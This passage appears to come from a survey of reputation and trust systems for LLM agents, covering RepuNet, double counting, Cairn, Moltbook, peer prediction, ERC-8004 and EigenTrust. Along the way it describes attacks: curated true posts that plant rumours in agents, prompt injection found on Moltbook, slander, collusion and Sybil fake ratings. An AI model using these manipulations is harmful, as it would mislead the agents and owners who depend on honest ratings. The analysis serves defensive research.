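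Zhu and colleagues conclude that binary signals can't fully replace written gossip. Their results support a weaker claim, because agents recovered about four fifths of the lost cooperation once they agreed on what the digits meant. Four models still did worse than with written messages, but each difference is small compared with the variation between runs. Words may have helped in this test mainly because agents already agree on what they mean.

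### RepuNet and the choice of partners

Agents that can meet again can also defend themselves against a bad partner by leaving. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes RepuNet, a reputation system for multi-agent systems (MASs) that includes this option and combines gossip with direct experience.

After each encounter, an agent writes a short description of its partner and scores it from −1 to 1. It then decides whether to keep the partner, and whether to gossip about it to an agent of its choice. The listener rates the gossip's credibility on a five-point scale, based on the speaker's reputation and how much of the gossip it heard earlier was unbelievable. The listener then updates its opinion of the target and may drop that agent as a partner.

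Unlike TRAVOS, RepuNet relies on the speaker's general reputation, so it is open to Klos and La Poutré's objection that a good worker can be a poor judge of others.

Ren and colleagues ran groups of 20 agents, mostly on GPT-4o mini, in three settings: a prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary energy-saving programme and an investment game. The table gives cooperation rates over the last five rounds, averaged across five runs.

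| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputations, no gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip, no reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

RepuNet clearly raised cooperation, but gossip contributed only two to four points of the gain. The agents could learn most of what they needed from their own encounters. In ALIGN's donation game, where an agent knows nothing first-hand about its next partner, gossip accounted for nearly all of the gain in cooperation. The content of RepuNet's gossip may also have limited its value. In the energy-saving programme, about 90% of it was positive, which does little to help a listener avoid free riders.

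Zhu and colleagues criticise RepuNet for relying on altruistic agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, the prompts described ten of the 20 agents as altruistic and cooperative, and the other ten as self-interested, even at others' expense. The experiment therefore can't show whether RepuNet would work in a wholly selfish population.

But the altruists can't explain the whole result. Cooperation fell to 9% without RepuNet, and if the 93% rate counts all agents equally, the selfish half must have cooperated at least 86% of the time. The choice of GPT-4o mini is a more serious concern, because in Zhu and colleagues' tests it helped others even when it was told to be selfish and had nothing to gain. However, Ren and colleagues repeated the prisoner's dilemma on two other models, and RepuNet raised cooperation from 10% to 95% on Qwen3 Plus and from 25% to 95% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

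### Three reports of one record

Gossip can mislead even when every speaker is honest. In one ALIGN game, an agent named Luke complained of "Max's repeated defection, including in this round". Under the rules, Luke could have met Max only once, so he must have learned of the earlier defections from the log. A reader who treats Luke's message as new evidence of several defections will count the earlier ones twice.

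The Beta count shows how much harm this can do. Suppose a planner has seen a coder succeed at 8 tasks in 10 and tells two colleagues. All three then report "8 in 10" to the release manager, who adds the counts and gets 24 successes and 6 failures. The mean rises from 0.75 to 0.78, and the standard deviation falls from 0.12 to 0.07. The apparent chance that the coder can succeed at least 70% of the time rises from 69% to 87%, although all three reports are based on the same 10 tasks.

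Discounting unreliable reporters wouldn't prevent this error, because all three are telling the truth. The release manager can't detect it by reading the reports more carefully either. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proves that no rule can always tell copies from independent confirmation by their content alone. Suppose a fix has a 50% chance of working before anyone reports, and two agents who are each right 70% of the time both predict that it will work. If the second agent copied the first, the chance that the fix will work is 70%. If the two judged independently, it is about 84%. The messages are identical in both cases, so a receiver that sees only the messages must be wrong in at least one of them.

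Bara also measured the effect with a small language model, which estimated each company's revenue from invented memos that were slightly wrong about the true figure. A method that treated all reports as independent produced ranges meant to contain the true figure 95% of the time. They did so 94% of the time with one report, but only 26% of the time with 32 reports on the same memo. Ranges from a method that allowed for the shared memo contained the true figure between 85% and 94% of the time. When each of 16 reports came from a different memo, the two methods performed equally well.

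A standard formula gives the value of such reports. If the errors of k reports have a correlation of ρ, together they are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent reports. In Bara's experiment, the errors in the memo alone gave a correlation of 0.33, which would make 32 reports worth about 2.8 independent ones. But copies of the same model also tended to misread a memo in the same way. Including this raises the correlation to about 0.81, and the 32 reports are then worth only 1.2.

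Removing reports that look alike is a poor solution. Bara tested software that grouped reports with similar explanations and counted each group as one source. Changing how similar the reports looked altered the software's count by 1.4 groups on average, while a fourfold change in the number of real sources altered it by only 0.04.

### Agreement among readers of one feed

Agents can also share a mistake without copying one another. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) gave five separate copies of an agent the same social media feed. Each post was true, but an attacker had selected and arranged the posts to suggest a rumour they didn't establish. The agents often supplied the missing connection themselves and then treated it as fact.

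Combining their opinions did little to correct the error. A majority vote accepted 60% to 75% of the rumours, depending on the group of models. Another model, acting as judge, read the original feed as well as the five agents' reports and still accepted 58% to 70%. A vote helps when voters make different mistakes, but these five had the same evidence and the same underlying model, so their agreement added little.

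Checking the evidence worked better than counting opinions. Hu and colleagues built a monitor that warns the agent if it finds no post that directly supports the claim. They also let the agent answer "uncertain". Together these changes improved the accuracy of four models by 5.6 to 29 percentage points, although the test doesn't separate their effects. The monitor would also raise false alarms about conclusions that follow only from several posts combined.

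### Recording where a claim came from

Double counting is easy to avoid when reports record their origin, or provenance. If the planner numbers each task and every report lists the tasks it covers, the release manager can see that all three reports describe tasks 1 to 10 and count them once. The same method handles partial overlap. If a tester also reported on tasks 6 to 15, the total would be 15 tasks, whereas simple addition would give 20.

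ALIGN comes close to this because each action has one witness, although a witness can repeat older gossip, as Luke did. A RepuNet listener stores the speaker's name and a summary of the gossip, but not which events the speaker observed.

Written profiles also need to separate what an agent saw from what it concluded. "Two database fixes failed" is an observation, while "the coder is careless" is an interpretation that three other agents might repeat until it looks well supported. Hu and colleagues suggest that agents record which evidence supports a conclusion and which connections they added themselves. A later agent could then find the conclusions that need correcting if a premise turns out to be false. Hu and colleagues didn't test this proposal.

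Once a receiver knows that several reports share a source, it still has to decide how much they are worth. Simply counting each source once can throw away good evidence. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave four models puzzles with two sources and three reports from each. Every report was right 65% of the time, and the researchers varied how far reports from the same source shared their errors. Starting from even odds, three agreeing reports from one source justify these levels of confidence:

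| Correlation between reports from the same source | Worth in independent reports | Justified confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 69% |
| 1 (exact copies) | 1.0 | 65% |

An instruction to count each source once is right only for exact copies. When the reports' errors were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost perfect answers without the instruction. With it, they obeyed in all 744 cases and their typical error rose to about 21 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5 also did worse with the instruction when errors were independent, but better when the reports were copies. GPT-6 Luna followed the instruction in only 165 of the 744 cases with independent errors, yet its answers improved slightly. A developer who checked only whether the models obeyed would misjudge which ones the instruction had helped. Shao and colleagues recommend measuring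 each model's accuracy with and without the instruction.

Bara points out that provenance records have limits too. Two reports that list different sources may also share an unrecorded source. A reporter that wants to seem independent can leave out where it got its information. And a language model asked only to paraphrase a report may add something from its training, so the paraphrase is no longer a pure copy.

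When the origin is unknown, engineers who combine sensor readings often use a cautious rule such as covariance intersection, which Shao and colleagues describe among the older remedies. It avoids overconfidence however the readings are correlated, and combining an estimate with itself leaves it unchanged. A rule with that property would treat three reports of 8 successes in 10 as a single report, even if three agents had each watched ten different tasks. In that case, the release manager would lose two thirds of the evidence.

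## Cairn and a shared store of ratings

*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a public service that keeps a permanent log for agents with different owners. ALIGN's gossip log, by contrast, lasted for one game among nine agents. An agent using Cairn looks up a tool, a data source or another agent before using it and posts a rating afterwards. Without a shared store, every agent has to find out for itself which services have stopped working or return outdated numbers.

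A rating has a score from 0 (harmful) to 1 (flawless), which the rater chooses by matching what happened to a list of descriptions. It also has a weight, usually 1 if the rater used the target and 0.5 if the rater only inspected it. The rater can add its reasons, the type of failure, and separate scores for qualities such as accuracy, cost and safety. Agents that use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, can automate the rating. After a tool call, a small judge model reads the call and an excerpt of the result, then writes the rating.

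Each rating describes one interaction, so the log avoids the double counting that occurs when agents repeat gossip. It doesn't guarantee independent opinions, though, because reading a target's score beforehand may influence how an agent judges its own experience with that target.

### Decay, confidence and shrinkage

Cairn's scorer is a Beta count that forgets. It keeps two numbers for each target, α for successes and β for failures, and both start at 1. When a rating arrives Δt days after the previous one, the scorer first moves both numbers back towards 1:

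α ← 1 + (α − 1) × 2^(−Δt/3)

β ← 1 + (β − 1) × 2^(−Δt/3)

Evidence therefore loses half its force every three days. The scorer then adds the new rating, with score s and weight w:

α ← α + ws

β ← β + w(1 − s)

When an agent looks up the target, the scorer applies the decay up to that moment and calculates four quantities:

mean μ = α / (α + β)

remaining evidence n = α + β − 2

confidence c = n / (n + 3)

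composite score = cμ + (1 − c) × 0.5

The last step is shrinkage. It pulls the score towards 0.5, and the pull is stronger when there is less evidence. In Chard and colleagues' example, a new target receives one fully negative rating, so α is 1 and β is 2. The mean is 1/3 and the confidence is 1/4, which gives a composite of 1/4 × 1/3 + 3/4 × 1/2, or 0.458. The Beta count alone would have given 0.33. Here are some other records under the same formulas:

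| Record | Mean | Confidence | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ratings | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| One fully negative rating | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| Eight successes in ten, all just now | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| The same record after three days | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| The same record after nine days | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Ten failures, nine days ago | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.44 |

Cairn returns the confidence with the composite, so an agent can distinguish a target that nobody has rated from one that hundreds of raters found mediocre. It does not recommend targets with a confidence below 0.3.

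The composite is a poor guide for choosing between a popular tool and a rarely used one. A tool that gets one perfect rating every day never scores above 0.72, because old ratings fade as fast as new ones arrive. A tool that works 80% of the time and gets 100 ratings a day scores about 0.80. The means, 0.85 and 0.80, rank the two correctly, and an agent could recover both means from the composite and the confidence.

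Decay also helps bad targets. Ten failures in a row should count heavily against a target, but after nine idle days its composite is back to 0.44. A malicious tool can therefore nearly clear its record by waiting, without taking a new name. In Jøsang and Ismail's version, old feedback faded only as new feedback arrived, so an idle agent kept its record. Decay based on elapsed time suits services that may change without warning, but a three-day half-life is short for a stable disposition.

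An agent that saves a copy of a score can miss this drift. Cairn calculates the decay whenever someone looks up a score, but stores the result only when a new rating arrives. If an agent saved the table's score of 0.69 and checked its copy nine days later, it would still see 0.69, but a new look-up would return 0.53. The next rating would make Cairn's stored score jump. Chard and colleagues advise agents to treat a score as a dated observation and look it up again before acting on it.

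### Slander and the honest majority

Chard and colleagues tested the scorer on simulated agents that answered one another's requests and rated the answers. They averaged the results over 100 runs and set the constant in the confidence formula to 5 instead of 3. When agents that sometimes failed received honest ratings, their final scores differed from their true success rates by only 0.017 on average.

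The next experiment added slanderers, which gave every peer a score of 0. While slanderers were a clear minority, the system almost never flagged an honest agent as bad. As their share of the raters approached half, it suddenly began to flag nearly all of the honest agents. Groups of colluders, which praised one another and gave everyone else 0, produced a similar pattern. When agents chose partners at random, the scorer detected the colluders while they were a minority, but detection collapsed once they were not.

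The suddenness probably comes from turning a score into a verdict. Suppose an agent never fails and has many ratings. Its score settles near 0.6 if 40% of its raters are slanderers, and near 0.45 if 55% are. The scores differ by only about 0.15, but a cut-off at 0.5 treats the agent as good in the first case and bad in the second. Slander does harm well before the verdict changes, because with 40% slanderers the agent has the same score as an honestly rated one that fails four times in ten. That misleads anyone using the score to choose a partner or decide how much work to check.

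TRAVOS could resist a lying majority because it scored each reporter on its past reports. Cairn's formula has no trust weight for individual raters, only the weight each rater assigns to its own evidence, so a slanderer keeps its full influence no matter how often it has lied. The formula also limits the effect of each rating without limiting the combined effect of one rater's ratings. Chard and colleagues acknowledge that Sybil identities remain a fundamental threat.

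### The filter that stopped the evidence

An obvious way to use Cairn is to refuse any partner with a low score. Chard and colleagues tested how this would affect the detection of persistent liars, agents that always gave wrong answers but rated others truthfully. They measured detection with F1, the score that Abdurahman and colleagues used for trait judgements. Here it combines precision, the share of flagged agents that really are liars, with recall, the share of liars that the system flags:

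F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| How agents chose a partner | F1 for detecting liars |
|---|---|
| At random | 1.00 |
| With probability proportional to the composite | 0.94 |
| Only partners with a composite of at least 0.5 and a confidence of at least 0.2 | 0.07 |

If all the flags were correct, an F1 of 0.07 would mean catching only about one liar in 28. The filter fails because it prevents agents from gathering more evidence about a liar. Under the simulation's settings, a liar's first wrong answer lowers its composite from 0.5 to 0.47, which is too low to pass the filter, so no one uses or rates it again. The single bad rating is too little to establish that it is a liar, and it fades within days.

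Agents using the filter avoided the liars, so a low F1 doesn't mean that they were cheated more often. The filter instead harms honest agents that fail once or receive one slanderous rating, since it treats them like liars and gives them no chance to recover. It also harms agents that don't use it, which find no clear warning when they look up a liar. Its confidence requirement shuts out newcomers too, because even one perfect rating gives a confidence of only 0.17.

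Choosing partners in proportion to their scores avoids most of this because agents with bad scores still get a little work. It also helped with agents that behaved well at first and then turned bad. The scorer caught 95% of these within the simulated period and the rest when the simulation ran longer. After being caught, such an agent received few requests, its bad ratings faded, other agents tried it again, and new failures lowered its score once more. Somebody gets a wrong answer each time this cycle repeats. For dangerous tools, a deliberate test on a harmless task would be a better source of fresh evidence than waiting until someone else is harmed.

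### Why searches miss failures

An agent that doesn't yet know which tool it needs can describe its task, and Cairn will search the written reasons in past ratings for similar work. Chard and colleagues tested this search on Cairn's own log of 933 ratings of 218 tools and data sources. For each query, they used the task recorded in a rating and hid that rating's text from the search. Over 894 queries, the search ranked the tool the agent had used first 36% of the time and in the top five 65% of the time.

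The top-five rate was 34% for targets with mostly negative ratings, against 72% for the others. The search looks for text similar in meaning to the task, and reports of failure resemble tasks less than reports of success do. A satisfied rater might write that a tool "converted the lattice constants to nanometres", which is close to what the next agent will ask for, whereas a complaint that it "timed out twice and returned an error page" could describe any tool.

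This bias is partly harmless, since an agent looking for a recommendation doesn't want broken tools at the top of the list. It is dangerous if the agent already has a tool in mind, searches by task and takes the absence of complaints as a good sign. Looking up the tool by name avoids the problem because Cairn then returns its score even if it is low.

The log also has only about four ratings per target. If a target received four full-weight ratings at once, its confidence would fall below the level for recommendations in about five days. A store with this half-life needs a steady supply of ratings, and Chard and colleagues expect agents to provide it because agents work continuously and can write reviews automatically. They note that earlier reputation systems for web services remained prototypes because they lacked raters.

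### Five thousand agents on Moltbook

For a larger test, Chard and colleagues used Moltbook, a social network launched in January 2026 on which only AI agents can post. Agents comment and vote on one another's posts and accumulate a reputation score called karma. The researchers had a judge model, Gemma-4-31B, rate about three comments from each of the 5,000 most active commenters, producing 14,966 ratings.

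The judge gave 73% of the agents an average score above 0.65 and 10% an average below 0.35. The low-scoring agents seemed mostly lazy rather than malicious. Their comments scored 0.73 for good faith but 0.23 for reasoning, and the judge most often flagged them for low effort and self-promotion. The judge also found 18 attempts at prompt injection, in which text contains hidden or disguised commands meant for the model reading it.

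These ratings barely correlated with the agents' upvotes (0.03) or karma (0.02) on Moltbook. Median karma was 117 in the low group and 116 in the high group. Chard and colleagues conclude that karma measures popularity, which carries almost no information about trustworthiness.

On Moltbook, karma may not even measure popularity. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6.7 million comments from the network's first weeks and found that 97.3% had no upvotes. Most agents there followed a checklist that they downloaded from the site every 30 minutes. The checklist included commenting but never listed upvoting as an explicit step, so the agents seldom upvoted. Karma had a correlation of only 0.05 with an agent's activity, and the agent with the most karma had written four posts. The low correlation is weak evidence against votes in general, because votes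 this sparse could hardly correlate with anything, but the study does show that a rating system can look complete while containing almost no judgements.

The quality scores in the comparison are also a problem, because they came from a language model. A second judge, Claude Sonnet, rated 3,306 of the same comments, and its scores had a correlation of 0.85 with Gemma's. The two agreed almost perfectly on very good and very bad comments, but around the middle of the scale they differed by 0.23 on average, enough to turn a 0.5 into a 0.73. This shows that different models apply the written scale fairly consistently, but the ratings could still be wrong, since two models can both give fluent text higher scores than it deserves.

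Gemma may have been lenient. Zerhoudi and colleagues ran comments through a program trained on human debates, which classified 64.6% of them as having no argumentative connection to the post they answered. The two results don't strictly conflict, because the samples were different and a comment can be polite and relevant without supporting or disputing anything. But the first result alone gives a much better impression of the network.

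Nobody checked the ratings against anything the agents did. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) notes that these agents also serve as personal assistants and coding tools, with Moltbook as a side activity. It is an open question whether a thoughtful commenter is also a reliable coder. Cairn's formula suitably limits the effect of so few ratings. Three ratings at half weight can move a composite by at most 0.07, so none of the 5,000 agents could have scored above 0.57 or below 0.43.

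### Paying raters with peer prediction

Automatic rating solves the problem that made Moltbook's votes fail, but it gives raters no reason to be honest, because Cairn's formula doesn't reward true ratings or penalise false ones. A rater might gain by praising its owner's tools or disparaging a competitor's, and often no later outcome would show that the rating was false.

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, proposed paying raters according to one another's reports. Their method, peer prediction, uses each rater's report to forecast what another rater will report, then pays the first rater according to the forecast's accuracy. Paying raters simply for agreeing would not work, because if a tool with an excellent record fails for one rater, that rater still expects it to work for the next and would earn more by hiding the failure.

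Suppose half of all tools are reliable and work 85% of the time, and the other half work 45% of the time. A rater tries a new tool once. If it reports "worked", Bayes' rule puts the chance that a second rater will report "worked" at 71%. If it reports "failed", the chance is 54%. The system pays the first rater the natural logarithm of the probability that its forecast gave to the second rater's actual report:

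| First rater's report | Forecast of "worked" | Pay if the second reports "worked" | Pay if the second reports "failed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Worked" | 71% | −0.34 | −1.24 |
| "Failed" | 54% | −0.62 | −0.78 |

(The system can add a constant to make all the payments positive.)

Now suppose the tool failed. The rater estimates that the second rater will report "worked" with probability 0.54. An honest report has an expected payment of 0.54 × (−0.62) + 0.46 × (−0.78), or −0.69, compared with −0.75 for a false report of "worked". The honest report therefore has the higher expected payment, even though the second rater is more likely to report "worked".

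The advantage is only about 0.06, so it won't deter a rater with much to gain from lying. Miller and colleagues suggest multiplying all the payments. If the rater would gain one point by praising the tool, the payments would have to be about 16 times as large, and the system would have to know roughly how much the rater could gain by lying. The method also assumes that the tool's quality stays the same from one rater to the next. Miller and colleagues warn that if a seller deliberately varies its service, one rater's experience could stop predicting another's.

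A better-known weakness is that honesty is a rater's best strategy only if the other raters are honest. If everyone reports "worked" without trying the tool, each rater gets −0.34, and anyone who reports a failure gets −0.62. Uninformative reporting is therefore also an equilibrium, and raters get more from it than from honesty, which averages −0.63 in this example. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) shows that a modified payment rule can make honesty the equilibrium with the highest payments when there are only two possible reports.

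People do settle on the uninformative equilibrium. In *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014), small groups played a repeated game in which each player privately received one of two sweets and reported which it was. Players earned an average of $0.91 a round if everyone reported honestly, but $1.50 or $1.20 each, depending on the sweet, if everyone always named the same one. Over 20 rounds, the share of groups that settled on the $1.50 report rose from 8% to about 46%, and only about 5% ended up honest. When uniform reports paid less than honesty, hardly any groups settled on them, but none settled on honesty either. When players received a flat payment and their reports weren't compared, two thirds were honest throughout. Honesty took no effort in this game, so the result applies less well to raters who must work to form an opinion.

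Comparing reports on several targets removes the reward for always giving the same answer. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) builds on a rule by Dasgupta and Ghosh that gives two raters 1 point if they agree about the same tool and deducts 1 point if their reports on two different tools match. Raters who always report "worked" therefore score zero. In the example above, honest raters agree about the same tool 62.5% of the time and match on different tools 54.5% of the time, so they average 0.08 points.

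Shnayder and colleagues cite the objection that raters may still coordinate on a signal that is easier to observe than quality. Language models seem especially exposed to this, since two copies of one model could form the same impression from a tool's description and report it without using the tool. One proposed remedy is to check a random fraction of the ratings against the truth, but this requires someone who can establish the truth.

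*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapted peer prediction to language models' answers. A small model predicts one participant's answer with and without seeing a second participant's answer, and the second participant is scored on how much its answer improves the prediction. Small models that judged answers directly did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, whereas peer prediction remained useful when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the small model. Cairn's automatic ratings come from small judges, so they may be unreliable for much larger agents. However, Qiu and colleagues scored answers to questions, not ratings of other agents, where participants may have a stake in the result.

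Cairn would still need an honest majority if it used peer prediction. In the example with the new tool, a rater who expects everyone else to report "failed" scores −0.78 for joining them and −1.24 for reporting truthfully that the tool worked. Once slanderers dominate, honest raters also score better by slandering.

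## The ERC-8004 registry and fake reviewers

Anyone who can open accounts freely can use them to post false bad reviews, without recruiting other reviewers to do it. This has become a practical problem for ERC-8004, a standard for registering and rating AI agents on a blockchain. A blockchain is a public record that many computers keep jointly and no single owner can edit. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed the standard in *ERC-8004* so that agents from different organisations could find and hire one another without existing trust. It has been live on Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, since January 2026 (*AgentValve*, 2026).

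### Three registries

Each registry is a program on the blockchain that anyone can call for a small fee.

- The identity registry gives each agent a number and an owner. The number points to a registration file with the agent's name, description and services. The owner can transfer it to someone else.
- The reputation registry stores ratings.
- The validation registry would record independent checks of an agent's work, for example by a party that runs the same job again.

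A rating contains the agent's number, the reviewer's address (its account on the blockchain), a value, the number of decimal places and two tags. A value of 9,950 with two decimal places means 99.5. The tags are free text, such as "reachable" or "revenues", and the reviewer can add a link to a file with more detail. The registry returns the average over whichever reviewers and tags the asker selects. It has no official score, so the asker has to decide which reviewers to believe.

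The program rejects ratings from the agent's registered owner or operator, and ratings with values beyond ±10³⁸. It doesn't check whether the reviewer ever used the agent, what a tag means, or whether two addresses belong to the same person. An owner can therefore send a little money to a new address and rate their own agent from there.

The first draft required an agent to authorise a client before the client could review it. A later draft, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, kept this requirement and limited scores to between 0 and 100. The deployed version has neither rule. In the public discussion of *ERC-8004*, one commenter had argued for dropping the authorisation requirement because it inhibited feedback without stopping Sybils. The commenter was right that it didn't prevent inflated ratings, since an agent can authorise its own fake clients, but it did make slander harder, because a stranger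 couldn't rate an agent that had never accepted its job.

### Ratings on three blockchains

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected the registrations and ratings on Ethereum and two cheaper blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, up to 13 May 2026. They found no validation registry in operation, so ratings were the only evidence of quality available under the standard.

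| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings that cite no payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median fee for posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

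The share with a working service is probably even lower, because Xiong and colleagues checked whether the file declared a service without testing whether it answered. ASPERN, a data site with no named author, contacted 2,088 agent hosts on 30 November 2026 and got a successful response from 279, or 13%.

Most of the empty registrations are not necessarily fraudulent. One platform registered 6,975 agents on Base and transferred nearly all of them to separate addresses, perhaps for later use. But the registration totals are a poor measure of how many distinct agents exist. The same one-sentence description of an AI trading agent appears in 49,187 registrations, almost all on BNB Smart Chain.

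The ratings are hard to compare because some reviewers recorded revenue in dollars in the same field that others used for scores. Selecting a single tag doesn't solve this, because reviewers used the tag "review" for both scores out of 5 and scores out of 100. An agent with 5 out of 5 and 90 out of 100 would average 47.5. Koster's agents learned to translate one another's ratings, but only by comparing many experiences they had shared, and most reviewers here left no evidence of any experience. For 159 agents with ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, the correlation between their average scores on the two chains was only 0.05.

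A single rating can also move an average anywhere. If an agent has n ratings with a mean of m, one more rating moves the mean to a target τ if its value is

(n + 1)τ − nm.

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would lower its mean to zero.

Limiting values to between 0 and 100 would stop this attack, but an attacker could still raise an agent's mean more slowly by adding ratings of 100. Raising the mean of n ratings from m to τ would take n(τ − m)/(100 − τ) such ratings, rounded up. An agent with four ratings that average 80 would need four more to reach 90. Counting only ratings that seemed to use a 100-point scale, the median agent on each blockchain needed just one more rating of 100 to reach 90, mainly because agents had so few ratings.

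On Base, that one rating costs $0.0027. Among agents there with at least one payment that Xiong and colleagues could trace to them, the median total was $0.70, about 259 times the cost of the rating. That total is revenue the agents had already earned, and a better score might not bring an attacker that much extra, but even a tiny gain would cover the cost of the rating.

### Reviewers with the same funder

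A new address needs money for fees before it can post a rating, and the blockchain records who first sent it money. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer back through its first funder, that funder's first funder, and so on. They flagged as probable Sybils the reviewers whose trails led to the same source, then recalculated every agent's score without them.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
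|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Flagged reviewers wrote less than half of the ratings on Ethereum, so most rated agents there still had some feedback after those ratings were removed. On the other two chains, most rated agents had none left.

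Some of the groups are very unlikely to be independent customers. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of all ratings on that chain. These ratings covered 312 agents, and 73% of the scores were exactly 70. On Base, one operator funded 80 addresses, each of which gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the addresses never made another transaction.

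The flag is less certain for individual reviewers, because unrelated people can share a funder. A cryptocurrency exchange sends money to thousands of customers, and a platform may fund a separate address for each of its users. Xiong and colleagues excluded funders that were programs, but they don't mention excluding exchanges, and they give no error rate. The flag can also miss Sybils. By itself, it would not have linked the 80 addresses on Base, because they got their money through a program.

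On Base, 92.6% of the few ratings that cite a payment came from flagged reviewers, the same rate as for ratings with no evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that citing a payment means little, because nobody checks the claim. But 669 of these 770 ratings cited a payment that took place, and at least 612 of those 669 came from flagged reviewers. The payments may have gone to agents other than the ones rated, or the reviewers may have been paying themselves. Some of the reviewers may also have been real customers whose addresses one platform had funded.

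A shared funder is therefore good evidence of a common origin and weaker evidence of dishonesty. An automated service could rate agents honestly from 20 addresses, but an agent that counted those ratings as 20 independent opinions would still give the service too much weight. Among agents that still had feedback after the flagged ratings were removed, those ratings had raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain, which simple self-promotion doesn't explain.

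Counts that don't depend on tracing funders also suggest that few agents have independent reviews. By about the start of December 2026, ASPERN had counted 911,582 ratings, and ten addresses had written 34% of them. Of the 236,802 rated agents, 92% had exactly one reviewer. However, OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* found that agents that were more active on Ethereum had higher adjusted reputations, in data up to June 2026. This needn't mean that the ratings measure quality, since busier agents have more opportunities to receive feedback.

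### Six recommended changes

Xiong and colleagues recommend that the next version of the standard should:

- distinguish working agents from empty registrations with one standard test;
- give each tag a fixed unit and range;
- replace the plain average with a median or trimmed mean, and cap each reviewer's influence (one reviewer on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times);
- require each rating to refer to a payment or task that the program can verify;
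- make influence more expensive as the money at stake grows, for example through a deposit that a dishonest reviewer loses;
- group reviewers by funder or verified identity and limit what each group can contribute.

They haven't tested these changes. A median would stop one extreme rating from ruining a score, but like Cairn's formula, it fails once fake ratings outnumber honest ones, as they may already do on BNB Smart Chain and Base. Proof of payment would add little to the cost of a fake rating if the attacker owns both the reviewer and the agent, because the money comes back. Grouping reviewers by funder would catch careless attackers, but others could fund each address with a separate withdrawal from an exchange.

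No revision of the reputation registry appears to have followed by early December 2026. In the *ERC-8004* discussion, one developer says people are revising the validation registry and offers an extension for cases with several validators.

### EigenTrust with three agents

The main technical defense against fake reviewers is to weight each review by the reviewer's own reputation, so that a thousand accounts nobody trusts have no influence. Sepandar Kamvar, Mario Schlosser and Hector Garcia-Molina published the best-known method, EigenTrust, in 2003. They designed it for file-sharing networks, where some users offered fake files.

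Each agent counts its good dealings with every other agent, subtracts the bad ones, and replaces any negative result with zero. It then divides these balances by their total, so that the trust it gives out adds up to 1. This prevents anyone from gaining influence by giving very large scores.

Suppose a planner has a balance of 6 with a coder and 2 with a tester, so it gives them 0.75 and 0.25 of its trust. The coder has a balance of 3 with each of the others and gives each 0.5. The tester has a positive balance only with the planner and gives it all its trust. An agent's global score is the trust it receives from the others, weighted by their own global scores:

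planner = 0.5 × coder + 1 × tester

coder = 0.75 × planner

tester = 0.25 × planner + 0.5 × coder

EigenTrust solves these equations by starting with equal scores and recalculating them until they stop changing. When the scores are scaled to add up to 1, the planner gets 0.42, the coder 0.32 and the tester 0.26.

Now suppose the tester opens a fake account, and the tester and the account give all their trust to each other. Trust still flows from the planner and the coder to the tester, but none flows back to them. After enough rounds, the planner and the coder have scores of zero.

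EigenTrust counters this with pre-trusted peers, agents that the designers choose in advance, such as the network's founders. In every round, a fraction a of the total score goes to these peers, and the remaining 1 − a follows the agents' ratings. The table shows the scores if the planner is the only pre-trusted peer.

| | Planner | Coder | Tester | Fake account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.2, no fake account | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.22 | – |
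| a = 0.2, with fake account | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| a = 0.5, no fake account | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.14 | – |
| a = 0.5, with fake account | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

When a is 0.2, the planner and the coder keep some of their score, but the tester still rises from last place to first. Raising a to 0.5 leaves the tester with little gain, but the scores then depend heavily on which peers are pre-trusted, and an attacker that wins over one of them gains a great deal.

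EigenTrust also treats a good supplier as a good judge of other suppliers, which Klos and La Poutré warned against. TrustFlow, a newer system, partly addresses a related problem by scoring agents separately on each topic, so a good reputation for translation doesn't automatically carry over to coding.

### The Cheng–Friedman theorem

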